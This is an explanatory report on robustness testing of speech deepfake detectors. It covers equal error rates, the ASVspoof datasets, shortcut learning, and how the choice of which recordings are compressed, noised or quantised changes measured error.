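# Testing speech deepfake detectors with MP3 compression, added noise, loudness normalisation and mu-law quantisation

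## How speech deepfake detectors work and why they are tested on altered audio

A speech deepfake detector is a program that estimates whether a recording comes from a real person or a machine. Machine speech comes mainly from text-to-speech systems, which turn written words into speech, and voice conversion systems, which make one person's speech sound like another's. The newest systems can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) write in *ASVspoof 5* that listeners can no longer tell the best machine speech from real speech. Call centres, fraud investigators, forensic examiners and people who track disinformation have uses for a detector.

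Speech deepfake detection developed around speaker verification, the technology that lets a bank recognise a customer by voice, and its vocabulary reflects that origin. Researchers call real speech "bona fide" and machine-generated speech a "spoof", and they often call the detector a "countermeasure".

Researchers often test detectors by compressing recordings as MP3, adding noise, changing the loudness or rounding off the sample values, and then measuring how the error rate changes. These alterations, called perturbations, do not change a recording's true label, since a real person's voice is still real after MP3 compression. The results are easy to misread because they depend at least as much on which recordings are perturbed as on the perturbation itself.

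### From a recording to a decision

A detector receives a waveform, which is a list of numbers (16,000 for each second of sound in the datasets discussed below). It returns a single number, the score, which is higher when the recording looks more like bona fide speech. The scale is arbitrary, with some detectors giving scores between 0 and 1 and others giving anything from large negative to large positive values.

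A detector's score becomes a decision once someone chooses a threshold. The system accepts a recording as bona fide if it scores at or above the threshold and rejects it otherwise. A false rejection, or "miss", is bona fide speech that the system rejects, and a false acceptance, or "false alarm", is a spoof that it accepts. The term "false alarm" confuses newcomers because it refers to an accepted spoof, since bona fide speech is the class the detector looks for. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

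### Working out an equal error rate

The usual summary of a detector is its equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where false rejections and false acceptances are equally frequent. Take ten invented scores:

- Bona fide: 2.9, 2.1, 1.6, 0.8, −0.4
- Spoof: 1.1, 0.2, −0.7, −1.5, −2.3

Now slide the threshold upwards and count the errors.

| Threshold | Bona fide rejected | Spoofs accepted |
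|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.0 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.5 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 1.0 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 1.3 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

The two rates are equal at a threshold of 0.5, so the EER is 20%. With five recordings in each class, the rates change in steps of 20 percentage points. A real test set has thousands of recordings, so the rates change almost smoothly.

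An EER of 0% means that some threshold separates the two classes perfectly, and an EER of 50% means that the detector does no better than chance. At 100%, every spoof scores higher than every bona fide recording, so the detector separates the classes perfectly but in reverse. For example, if we multiply the ten scores above by −1 and set the threshold at −0.5, the detector rejects four of the five bona fide recordings and accepts four of the five spoofs, which makes an EER of 80%. Reversing the scores always turns an EER of 20% into 80%, or 1% into 99%. An EER far above 50% is therefore a sign that the scores reflect a real difference between the two sets of recordings, but in the wrong direction.

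All three cases have turned up in practice. Todisco, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *ASVspoof 2019*, report a public detection challenge in which the best entry had an EER of 0.22%, one had 49.60% and another had 92.36%. The team with 92.36% also got 92.64% on the challenge's other task, so it probably submitted its scores with the sign reversed. Correcting the sign turns 92.36% into 7.64%, slightly better than the stronger of the organisers' two baseline detectors (8.09%). Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, also got EERs close to 100%, but because of how they had altered the recordings.

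A weakness of the equal error rate (EER) is that finding the threshold where the two error rates meet requires the true labels, which users don't have for unknown recordings. They have to set the threshold beforehand, and the two errors are seldom equally serious.

### Three kinds of detector

The classical design pairs linear frequency cepstral coefficients (LFCCs) with a Gaussian mixture model (GMM). LFCCs describe compactly how the energy of a sound spreads over its frequencies. The baseline with the 8.09% EER, described in *ASVspoof 2019* (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, 2021), cuts the recording into overlapping windows of 20 milliseconds and computes 60 numbers for each: 20 coefficients, how fast they are changing, and how fast that change is changing. A GMM adds up bell-shaped curves, here 512, to describe where such sets of numbers tend to fall. The developer fits one GMM to bona fide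 training speech and another to spoofed training speech. The score is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of how probable the recording is under the bona fide model to how probable it is under the spoof model.

Jung, Heo and colleagues (2021) introduced AASIST, a neural network that works directly on about four seconds of raw waveform. A bank of 70 filters and further layers turn the waveform into a map of frequency against time. The network then builds two graphs from the map, one with frequency regions as nodes and the other with moments in time. Attention layers calculate how strongly each node relates to every other, within each graph and between them. The idea is that a speech synthesiser may leave traces in a certain frequency band, in the timing, or in some combination of the two. The network is small, with 297,000 parameters.

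Jung and colleagues trained AASIST three times from different random starting points. The best run had an EER of 0.83% on the 2019 data, and the average was 1.13%. An earlier network from the same group had EERs from 1.19% to 2.06% when only the starting point changed. That range is wider than the half-point change in EER that a perturbation might seem to cause.

The detectors that now win open competitions start from a self-supervised speech model, a large network that learns from unlabelled speech. One such model, XLS-R, was pre-trained on speech in 128 languages. Stretches of the speech were hidden, and the network had to pick the right content for each gap from among decoys. Tak, Todisco and colleagues (2022) replaced AASIST's input filters with XLS-R and trained the two together on labelled spoofs in *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0*.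 With augmentation, which means altering the training recordings so that the detector learns to tolerate such changes, they cut their baseline's error by almost 90%. In the latest ASVspoof challenge, the five leading entries among those allowed to use outside data all relied on self-supervised models. AASIST is still used to process the large model's output, and *SpAArSIST* (2026) is a simplified version of it.

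### The ASVspoof datasets

Most of the evidence on how altering audio affects detectors comes from the ASVspoof challenges, a series of public competitions that began in 2015. Three of their datasets are relevant to this report.

The ASVspoof 2019 LA dataset uses clean English sentences that 107 speakers read in a sound-treated chamber. LA stands for "logical access", where the attacker feeds fake speech straight into a system without a microphone. The training spoofs come from 6 speech-generation algorithms and the test spoofs from 13, of which 11 are not in the training data (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019, *ASVspoof 2019*).

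The ASVspoof 2021 organisers sent speech over real telephone and internet-calling lines for one task and compressed it with common social media formats for another. Entrants still had to train on the clean 2019 recordings.

ASVspoof 5 uses recordings that almost 2,000 volunteers made with their own equipment. The organisers passed part of the test speech, both genuine and spoofed, through codecs (methods for encoding audio in less space), including MP3.

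A detector built on XLS-R may have an advantage on ASVspoof 5 that it would not have on voices absent from XLS-R's training data. The bona fide speech in ASVspoof 5 comes from the English part of Multilingual LibriSpeech, which Tak and colleagues list among the sources of that training data.

These datasets also show why researchers use controlled perturbations. The best baseline of the 2021 challenge had an EER of 0.55% on the development data, which is clean and contains only familiar kinds of spoof, and 9.26% on the telephone task. The telephone task used audio sent over telephone lines, but its spoofs also came from algorithms missing from the training data, so the two figures alone cannot show how much each change contributed. If researchers alter a single property of one set of recordings, they can attribute the difference in error to that property.

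### Where the four alterations occur

MP3 compression is the most familiar of these alterations. People share voice clips as MP3 files, and websites re-encode what their users upload. *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used MP3, M4A and OGG to imitate speech posted online, including files encoded in one format and then another.

Almost every recording made outside a studio contains noise, such as traffic, other people talking, wind or the hiss of a cheap microphone. Testers mostly use white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies, because it is easy to generate and measure, though it only roughly resembles the noise of a busy street.

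Streaming platforms normalise loudness by turning loud tracks down and quiet ones up, so that listeners don't have to keep adjusting the volume. In its simplest form, normalisation multiplies every sample by the same constant. This adds no noise and removes no frequencies, so one might expect it not to affect detectors' results.

Mu-law quantisation, used in telephony, rounds sample values in finer steps for quiet sounds than for loud ones, so that speech stays intelligible with only 8 bits per sample. At the telephone rate of 8,000 samples a second, this gives 64 kilobits per second, the rate Liu and colleagues list for their mu-law calls. A real call also loses all frequencies above 4 kHz, so a test that applies mu-law alone reproduces only part of what a telephone does to a voice.

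These changes don't show whether a voice is synthetic, because they affect real speech too. For example, an honest caller's speech goes through the same telephone line as a fraudster's.

### Two questions that look alike

To test whether a detector still works on degraded audio, researchers alter both bona fide and spoofed recordings and compare the detector's equal error rate (EER) with its EER on clean audio. Li, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, tested 10 detectors on 18 kinds of alteration at graded strengths. They concentrated on alterations that left the audio at an acceptable quality, as judged by software that predicts human ratings. Most of the detectors were close to perfect on clean recordings, and most coped well with noise. Changes of pitch or speed and some kinds of compression harmed detection much more,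 even where the speech still sounded fine. Detectors built on large pre-trained models generally held up better than purpose-built ones. The study used a single dataset, whose spoofs all imitate recordings from one source, so its ranking of the alterations may not carry over to other speech.

Testing a detector on altered audio measures the effect of domain shift, a difference between training and test conditions that is unrelated to the class. For example, if an app is trained to recognise cows in daylight photographs and people use it at dusk, cows and horses both look darker. The darkness makes the task harder without favouring either answer.

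A detector might also use the degradation as a clue to the label. This would be a shortcut, a cue that happens to separate the classes in one dataset. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of networks that recognise cows well only when they are on grass. Most of the training photographs showed cows in pastures, so grass predicted "cow" well enough. The paper also describes a pneumonia detector that could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. Some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients than others, so the detector could guess the diagnosis fairly well from the hospital, but it did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

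Recordings can carry such a token too. Suppose a developer collects bona fide speech from a podcast site that serves MP3 files, and generates spoofs that have never been compressed. Traces of MP3 compression then appear only in the bona fide speech. A detector that has learned only to spot MP3 compression will do very well on this collection and on any test set built the same way. But it will reject uncompressed recordings of real people and accept spoofs saved as MP3s.

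More test data from the same source would not expose the problem. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network passed every test that kept this arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved.

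A tester can alter recordings to plant a cue and see whether the detector learns it. Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) did this in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures* by altering only one class of the training recordings. With MP3 compression, they could push the equal error rate (EER) to almost 0% or almost 100%, depending on which class they altered in the test set. Datasets can also contain accidental cues. For example, several research groups have found that the bona fide and spoofed recordings in ASVspoof data contain different amounts of silence.

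## Choosing which recordings to alter

Sahidullah and colleagues trained a GMM on the clean recordings of ASVspoof 2019 LA and then compressed parts of the test set as MP3. Without compression, the detector's EER was 7.92%. Compressing only the spoofs lowered it to 4.01%, compressing both classes raised it to 44.83%, and compressing only the bona fide speech raised it to 61.26%, which is worse than chance. The detector and the range of compression settings were the same whichever recordings were compressed.

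Testers could accurately report opposite effects of MP3 compression depending on which recordings they compressed. Compressing only the spoofs could make fakes easier to detect, while compressing everything could make the detector much less accurate.

These figures make sense if MP3 compression lowers the scores of both classes, but the bona fide scores more. The ten invented scores from the worked example above can show why, if compression takes 3.2 off every bona fide score and 1.6 off every spoof score.

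| Compressed test recordings | Bona fide scores | Spoof scores | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9, 2.1, 1.6, 0.8, −0.4 | 1.1, 0.2, −0.7, −1.5, −2.3 | 20% |
| Spoofs only | 2.9, 2.1, 1.6, 0.8, −0.4 | −0.5, −1.4, −2.3, −3.1, −3.9 | 0% |
| Both classes | −0.3, −1.1, −1.6, −2.4, −3.6 | −0.5, −1.4, −2.3, −3.1, −3.9 | 40% |
| Bona fide only | −0.3, −1.1, −1.6, −2.4, −3.6 | 1.1, 0.2, −0.7, −1.5, −2.3 | 60% |

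Compressing only the spoofs lowers their scores further below those of the bona fide speech, so they become easier to reject. Compressing only the bona fide recordings lowers their scores into the range of the spoof scores and below some of them. Compressing both gives an EER between these two cases, because the drop in spoof scores partly offsets the drop in bona fide scores. If both sets of scores dropped by the same amount, the EER would return to 20%, because it depends only on their relative positions. The real GMM's EER with both classes compressed was more than five times its clean EER, so compression must have done more than lower all the scores by the same amount.

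### Four groups of recordings

These experiments use four groups of recordings: training spoofs, training bona fide speech, test spoofs and test bona fide speech. The tester can alter each group or leave it clean, which gives 16 configurations. Sahidullah and colleagues defined ten of them, listed here under plain names.

| Configuration | Training spoofs | Training bona fide | Test spoofs | Test bona fide |
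|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing altered | clean | clean | clean | clean |
| All altered | altered | altered | altered | altered |
| Only training altered | altered | altered | clean | clean |
| Only test altered | clean | clean | altered | altered |
| Same class altered in both (bona fide) | clean | altered | clean | altered |
| Same class altered in both (spoofs) | altered | clean | altered | clean |
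| Opposite classes altered (bona fide, then spoofs) | clean | altered | altered | clean |
| Opposite classes altered (spoofs, then bona fide) | altered | clean | clean | altered |
| One test class altered (spoofs) | clean | clean | altered | clean |
| One test class altered (bona fide) | clean | clean | clean | altered |

Altering only the test set is the ordinary robustness test, and altering only the training set reverses the mismatch. Both are cases of domain shift, because the alteration doesn't indicate whether a recording is real or fake. When the tester alters real and fake recordings in both sets, training and test conditions match again. If the detector still does worse than its baseline, the alteration has probably destroyed information the detector needed, since it was trained on recordings altered in the same way.

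Altering the same class in training and test lets the detector learn a shortcut that also works on the test, such as treating noisy recordings as bona fide. If opposite classes are altered, so that noise marks bona fide speech in training and spoofs in the test, the same shortcut gives wrong answers.

If the training data stays clean and the tester alters one class of test recordings, as in the MP3 example, the detector has no planted shortcut to learn. The test shows which way the alteration shifts a trained detector's scores. It needs no retraining, so someone who has only bought access to a commercial detector can run it.

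Datasets usually also have a development set, which researchers use to choose between versions of a detector during training. Shim and colleagues always applied the same alterations to it as to the training set. If they had left it clean, they might have chosen the versions that relied least on the planted cue, which would have weakened the experiment.

### How to draw the alterations

A configuration settles only which groups the tester alters. To describe an experiment fully, Sahidullah and colleagues also specify the type of perturbation, the distribution of its setting, and a probability for each of the four groups. In symbols:

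x′ = f(x; z), with z drawn from P(z), applied with probability ρ

Here x is a recording, f is the perturbation, z is its setting (such as the bit rate of an MP3 file) and x′ is the altered recording. The probability ρ can differ from group to group. In a group of M recordings, ⌊ρM⌋ (ρM rounded down) are chosen at random and the rest are left unaltered. For example, 250 recordings are chosen when ρ = 0.25 and M = 1,001. Each chosen recording gets its own value of z.

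In their 2023 experiments on ASVspoof 2019 LA, Shim and colleagues altered either every recording in a group or none (a probability of 1 or 0). They tried five perturbations, one at a time, to keep the number of experiments manageable.

| Perturbation | Setting for each recording |
|---|---|
| MP3 compression | Bit rate from 16 to 256 kbps |
| White noise | SNR from 0 to 30 dB |
| Loudness normalisation | Target from −31 to −13 LUFS |
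| Non-speech zeroing | A chosen proportion of the non-speech frames |
| Mu-law quantisation | None: always 255 levels |

Non-speech zeroing is the only one of the five alterations that does not imitate a common change to audio. The researchers cut each recording into 25-millisecond frames, labelled each as speech or non-speech by its energy, and replaced a proportion of the non-speech frames with zeros. They included it because of the unequal silence in ASVspoof data.

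They tested three detectors: the LFCC-based GMM, a light convolutional neural network (LCNN) that also uses LFCCs, and a small version of AASIST with 85,000 parameters. Sahidullah and colleagues kept the GMM and paired AASIST with RawBoost, an augmentation that applies filtering and noise distortions directly to the training waveforms.

Training takes most of the computation in such a study. Each detector needs one training run on clean data and three for each perturbation (both classes altered, bona fide only, spoofs only). Five perturbations therefore take 16 runs per detector, enough for all ten configurations.

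### What happened to the two detectors

The table gives the GMM's EER in per cent for every configuration.

| Altered recordings | MP3 | Noise | Loudness | Non-speech zeroing | Mu-law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 7.92 | 7.92 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| All | 12.23 | 23.59 | 8.22 | 31.79 | 8.69 |
| Only training | 22.49 | 43.51 | 7.73 | 11.62 | 11.62 |
| Only test | 44.83 | 52.55 | 8.70 | 65.10 | 8.30 |
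| Bona fide in both | 0.00 | 0.00 | 7.61 | 2.40 | 0.41 |
| Spoofs in both | 0.00 | 0.01 | 7.83 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Training bona fide, test spoofs | 99.99 | 99.98 | 8.44 | 81.67 | 78.79 |
| Training spoofs, test bona fide | 97.85 | 99.99 | 9.00 | 90.53 | 82.02 |
| Test spoofs | 4.01 | 21.06 | 8.28 | 1.82 | 4.72 |
| Test bona fide | 61.26 | 32.28 | 8.32 | 87.18 | 12.92 |

The 7.92% baseline comes from Shim and colleagues, and everything else from Sahidullah and colleagues. The GMM figures that appear in both papers are identical, so the baseline should belong to the same detector. Oddly, two quite different perturbations have the same 11.62% entry for altering only the training data, which may be coincidence or a copying error.

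When the same class has MP3 compression or white noise in training and test, the GMM's EER is 0.00% or 0.01%. When one class is altered in training and the other in test, the EER is 97.85% or more. The GMM has learned to detect the compression or noise, so its EER depends on whether the test set alters the same class as the training set.

Applying mu-law quantisation to the whole test set barely changes the GMM's EER, which is 8.30%, so this experiment alone would not show that the GMM is sensitive to the alteration. When only one class is quantised, the EER is about 0.4%, and when the quantisation switches to the other class, it is around 80%. Loudness normalisation is the only perturbation that never affects the GMM much, with an EER between 7.61% and 9.00% in all configurations.

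White noise raises some scores and lowers others, whereas MP3 compression seems to push them in one direction. Adding noise to the test spoofs alone raises the GMM's EER to 21.06%, so some spoofs must score higher than they did when clean. Adding it to the bona fide speech alone raises the EER to 32.28%, so some bona fide recordings must score lower. When both classes are noisy, the detector performs at chance.

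AASIST with RawBoost had much lower error rates in most configurations, again in per cent.

| Altered recordings | MP3 | Noise | Loudness | Non-speech zeroing | Mu-law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.12 | 4.05 | 2.98 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| Only training | 2.31 | 3.50 | 2.31 | 1.54 | 1.84 |
| Only test | 3.71 | 14.71 | 2.31 | 1.62 | 1.78 |
| Bona fide in both | 0.88 | 0.22 | 2.20 | 1.33 | 1.98 |
| Spoofs in both | 0.52 | 0.01 | 1.32 | 0.56 | 1.62 |
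| Training bona fide, test spoofs | 35.96 | 99.82 | 7.79 | 1.90 | 2.26 |
| Training spoofs, test bona fide | 36.03 | 99.95 | 9.88 | 27.06 | 1.64 |
| Test spoofs | 1.62 | 1.06 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.62 |
| Test bona fide | 3.96 | 13.27 | 2.38 | 1.82 | 1.60 |

The paper's table has no figure for unaltered data here, which makes small changes hard to interpret. Applying mu-law to the test set gives an EER between 1.60% and 1.78%, whichever classes are altered, so the clean EER is probably close to that. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, since a network's random starting weights can change its EER by as much.

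Noise is still a nearly perfect shortcut for this detector, with EERs above 99.8% when the tester alters opposite classes. MP3 compression gives an EER of about 36%, which is bad but far from the GMM's reversal, and mu-law gives about 2%, which is no effect. RawBoost is a plausible reason for the smaller effects of MP3 and mu-law. It distorts training recordings whatever their label, so mild damage to the waveform stops being a reliable sign of either class. But the table has no column for AASIST without RawBoost, so the results don't separate the effect of the augmentation from that of the network.

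Adding noise only to the test set gives an EER of 14.71% when both classes are noisy, 13.27% when only the bona fide speech is noisy, and 1.06% when only the spoofs are noisy. Nearly all the added error comes from the detector mistaking noisy bona fide speech for spoofed speech.

Sahidullah and colleagues conclude that altering spoofs in training affects neural detectors more than altering bona fide speech, but their table supports this mainly for non-speech zeroing. For AASIST with RawBoost, the two opposite-class configurations give almost the same EER for MP3 (35.96% and 36.03%) and noise (99.82% and 99.95%), and with mu-law, altering the bona fide training speech has a slightly greater effect. With non-speech zeroing, the EER is 1.90% when the tester zeroes pauses in the training bona fide speech and the test spoofs, and 27.06% when the tester zeroes them in the training spoofs and the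 test bona fide speech.

### A misprint in the 2023 results

In the 2023 conference paper that people often cite for these experiments, one column of the results table is probably a copy of another. The LCNN and AASIST columns are the same to the second decimal place in all 21 rows, which two different networks would not produce. Shim and colleagues also fitted a regression model to each detector's scores and obtained clearly different coefficients for the two networks, so the scores must have differed.

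The preprint by Shim and colleagues does not show which one, because it has the same duplicated columns. Its record lists a single submission, in May 2023.

The duplicated column presumably describes one of the two networks. Its clean EER is 1.39%. When opposite classes are altered in the training and test data, the EER rises to 94.00% and 99.93% with MP3, 99.98% in both cases with noise, 48.54% and 41.98% with mu-law, 20.66% and 23.86% with loudness, and 3.52% and 35.67% with non-speech zeroing. When the same class is altered in both, the EER never exceeds 1.60%. Whichever network this is, it learned the MP3 and mu-law cues far more thoroughly than AASIST with RawBoost did. The figures from Sahidullah and colleagues are better to quote for a named neural detector.

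### When only some of the recordings carry the cue

Real collections seldom have a cue in all of one class and none of the other. Sahidullah and colleagues therefore varied the proportion of altered test recordings separately for spoofs and bona fide speech, and drew the EER as a heatmap with one class's proportion on each axis. They made one set of heatmaps for a clean training set, one for altered bona fide training speech and one for altered training spoofs. In training, they altered either all or none of a class, because partial alteration would have multiplied the number of training runs.

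With clean training data, the EER varies fairly little across the heatmaps. For MP3, noise and non-speech zeroing, it rises gradually as the share of altered bona fide speech grows, most visibly for the GMM. This agrees with the one-class results above, where altered bona fide speech caused most of the loss in detection performance.

In the heatmaps for biased training data, by contrast, the EER rises along the diagonal, from very low in the corner where the test data has the same bias to very high in the corner where the bias is reversed. The rise is largest for noise, with both detectors.

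A simple example explains the diagonal. Suppose a detector has learned only to treat noisy recordings as bona fide. It gives all noisy recordings a high score and all clean ones a low score, and the natural threshold lies between them. It then falsely rejects the clean bona fide recordings and falsely accepts the noisy spoofs.

| Noisy bona fide | Noisy spoofs | EER |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
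| 75% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 75% | 75% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

This detector performs at chance whenever the two shares are equal, even if none or all of the recordings have added noise. A test with equal shares therefore exposes a detector that relies wholly on the cue. Real detectors also pick up traces of synthesis, so their heatmaps are less extreme than this one.

### Finding out which class takes the damage

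A robustness test that alters both classes gives a single EER, which does not show whether the detector has started to reject real speech or accept fakes. For this reason, some researchers have begun to add tests that alter only one class.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested neural audio codecs, which are networks that compress speech into very few bits and then rebuild it, by coding only one class of recording at a time. They measured the EER for coded bona fide speech against clean spoofs, and for clean bona fide speech against coded spoofs. With the AASIST detector and low bit rates, DAC and EnCodec mainly made bona fide speech look fake, while coded spoofs stayed easy to reject. X-Codec mainly hid the traces of synthesis in spoofs. An ordinary test, which codes both classes, would have shown that all three codecs make detection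 worse but not which class each one affects.

They also measured how far coding moved AASIST's 160-number representation of each recording along the line from the average bona fide recording to the average spoof. DAC moved bona fide speech close to the spoofs but hardly moved the spoofs towards the bona fide speech.

Kim and colleagues warn against adding together the two EERs from altering one class at a time, because each has its own threshold. For the GMM under MP3 compression, those EERs were 4.01% and 61.26%, which add up to 65.27%, but the EER with both classes altered was 44.83%.

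If the threshold stays fixed, the effects of altering spoofs and altering bona fide speech add up. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) fixed a threshold using clean recordings and measured the detection cost, a weighted sum of the two kinds of error. Altering only the spoofs can then change only the false acceptances, so any further change when both classes are altered must come from rejected bona fide speech.

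One detector combined XLS-R with a graph network and was trained on ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data with a wide mix of augmentations. Adding white noise at 5 dB to only the spoofed recordings in the 2019 test set cut its detection cost by 23%, which on its own would have suggested that noise helps detection. Adding the same noise to both spoofed and genuine recordings made the cost more than six times as high.

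Adding silence gave the opposite result for a version of the detector trained only on the 2019 data with RawBoost. When Rubio and colleagues put four seconds of zeros at the start of the recordings, the detection cost rose from 0.004 to roughly 0.26 because the detector accepted spoofs that it had rejected before. The cost was almost the same whether they added the zeros only to the spoofs or to both classes.

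A benchmark can also produce a one-class failure unintentionally. In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes*, Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri (2025) report an EER of 19.26% on a sample of the ASVspoof 5 test set for a detector that was close to perfect on every kind of spoof. They traced the errors to codec-compressed bona fide speech. According to them, only the bona fide recordings in the test set went through codecs. Wang and colleagues write that they applied codecs to both classes, and their account is more reliable because they built the dataset. It also fits the GMM's results, where compressing both classes to MP3 in the same way hurt performance on bona fide speech more.

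One-class tests are not reliable measures of a detector's quality. Lopez and colleagues point out that a good result on a single class may only reflect a bias towards that class, at the expense of the other. For example, a detector that labelled every recording fake would classify all compressed spoofs correctly.

### Rules for a fair test

The main rule is to alter bona fide and spoof recordings with the same probability and the same range of settings, so that the alteration gives no clue to the label. A test that does this is class-symmetric. The probability can be below 1 as long as it is the same for both classes. Compressing 80% of the spoofs and 40% of the bona fide speech, for example, would make compression a weak shortcut to the label.

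Altering only one class in the training data can make a detector fail on altered recordings. Many new speech generators use a neural codec to produce their final waveform. Most of these generators are proprietary, so some developers instead train detectors on real speech that has been passed through such a codec and labelled as fake. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026) took detectors trained this way and tested them on audio in which both real and fake speech had gone through codecs. One detector had an EER of 1.01% on the original recordings of the Fake or Real dataset but averaged 51.2% on the compressed versions. Its developers had, in effect, altered only one class in training, so it treated codec traces as proof of fakery.

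It is arguable whether a real voice should still be labelled bona fide after passing through a neural codec. The codec may simply compress the speech, as in a messaging app, or it may be a step in forging it. Abdullah and colleagues count the result as bona fide, while other researchers have accepted either label, depending on the intended use. Anyone testing with neural codecs has to choose the label beforehand, because it determines which answers are errors.

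The settings should be random and independent of the label. If a tester saves every spoof at 32 kbps and every bona fide recording at 128 kbps, a detector can separate the classes by bit rate alone. Drawing a fresh setting for each recording from one common distribution avoids this. Using one fixed setting for every recording also treats both classes alike, but it covers only one point in the range, and if it is ever applied to only one class, it gives a detector the clearest possible cue. To avoid a perfectly predictable cue in peak normalisation, which sets the loudest sample to a chosen height, Rubio and colleagues drew their target levels from a narrow spread around 0.65 or 0.45. When comparing several detectors, it makes sense to draw the settings once and give every detector the same altered files, so that luck in the draw doesn't favour one of them.

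A fair test also scores clean copies of the recordings. The ASVspoof 2021 organisers included an uncompressed condition among the nine in their social media task, and Abdullah and colleagues kept all 158,713 original recordings alongside the 1,110,991 versions they made with seven codecs. On Fake or Real, AASIST had an EER of 44.13% on the originals and 16.12% after mild compression at 96 kbps with a conventional codec. Mild compression should not make a detector more accurate, so something about the original files probably raises AASIST's error rate. Without the clean scores, the 16.12% would have looked like damage from compression.

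Nothing else may change between the experiments. Sahidullah and colleagues held the number of recordings, the labels and the balance between the classes constant. For each detector, they also kept the same architecture, training loss, optimiser, number of passes through the data, batch size, augmentation recipe and rule for choosing the final version, and the same person ran all its experiments on the same computer set-up. These controls matter because mild perturbations often change a good detector's EER by less than a percentage point, and a different batch size could change it by as much.

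Finally, all the recordings should be saved in the same file format, with the same sampling rate and bit depth, because any difference could reveal which ones the tester had altered. Shim and colleagues decoded their MP3 files and saved every perturbed recording as 16-bit FLAC, a lossless format, to match the original dataset. For the 2021 challenge, the organisers likewise delivered compressed and uncompressed recordings as FLAC files, with no information about the processing. It is safest to read and rewrite the clean copies with the same software as well, because rewriting might leave small traces.

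### Why equal treatment can have unequal effects

Following these rules ensures that real and fake recordings get the same alterations, but the alterations may affect them differently because the two classes may already differ before they are altered.

Some bona fide recordings were already compressed at the source. Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets*, examined 39 datasets and found that many take their bona fide speech from the same few collections. Several of those collections, including LJSpeech, LibriTTS, LibriSpeech and Multilingual LibriSpeech, come from LibriVox, a library of audiobooks read by volunteers. LibriVox distributed the recordings behind LJSpeech as 128 kbps MP3 files, and OpenSLR, which hosts speech datasets, describes LibriTTS as derived from LibriVox MP3 files too. Such speech carries traces of MP3 compression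 even when the dataset stores it in a lossless format.

Suppose a tester applies the same MP3 compression to both classes of a dataset whose bona fide speech comes from MP3 audiobooks. That speech has already lost much of what the encoder discards, but the spoofs have not been compressed before. If the detector learned in training to treat MP3 traces as a sign of real speech, the EER will rise because the spoofs now have those traces too. The tester would probably conclude, wrongly, that MP3 compression hides the evidence of synthesis. The result is even harder to interpret if the synthesiser was trained on the same audiobooks, since its output may imitate some of the compression damage.

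The ASVspoof 2019 recordings come from a sound-treated room, so this should not affect the results in the tables above. It may well affect results on ASVspoof 5, whose bona fide speech comes from Multilingual LibriSpeech.

Pauses cause a similar problem in the 2019 data. According to *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026), Müller and colleagues found significantly longer silence at the beginning and end of the bona fide recordings than of the spoofs, and a model that knew only the length of the opening silence performed well above chance. Any perturbation that acts on pauses therefore has more silence to alter in bona fide speech. White noise fills the pauses with hiss, and non-speech zeroing sets them to zero. Even when both test classes were zeroed, the GMM's EER was 65.10%, which is worse than chance.

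An EER above 50% does not prove that the tester treated the two classes differently. Kim and colleagues passed both classes through DAC at 0.5 kbps and got an EER of 63.47% from AASIST.

One-class tests help here because they show whether the same treatment moves the classes by different amounts. Tracing the source and processing history of each class also helps, although Staněk and colleagues found that many datasets do not document how they used their source recordings. Repeating the test on a second dataset is a good check only if its bona fide speech comes from a different source. Two datasets built on LibriVox audiobooks can share the same hidden compression, so agreement between them is weak evidence.

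## Applying MP3 compression

An MP3 encoder shrinks a recording by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to miss, and a decoder rebuilds a waveform from what remains. This can make a detector less accurate, because the encoder may remove faint traces of synthesis and may also add artefacts that the detector misclassifies as such traces.

### How the encoder works

The figures below are for single-channel speech at 16,000 samples a second, the format of the ASVspoof datasets.

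The encoder first splits the sound by frequency, which loses almost no information. A bank of filters divides the sound into 32 bands, each 250 Hz wide, and a second transform divides each band into 18 parts. This gives 576 values, called frequency lines, about 14 Hz apart. Each set of 576 lines describes 36 milliseconds of new sound.

Next, a psychoacoustic model estimates how much error each group of lines can contain before a listener notices. A loud sound hides quieter sounds that are close to it in frequency or time, so the model allows larger errors near strong parts of the voice than elsewhere.

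The loss happens in the third step, quantisation. The encoder divides each line by a step size, raises the result to the power ¾ and rounds it to a whole number. For example, if three neighbouring lines have strengths of 40, 6 and 1 and the step size is 4, dividing gives 10, 1.5 and 0.25. The power turns these into 5.6, 1.4 and 0.35, which round to 6, 1 and 0. The decoder reverses the calculation and gets 43.6, 4 and 0. The faintest line is lost, and the error of 3.6 in the strongest line is larger than the faintest line's original strength.

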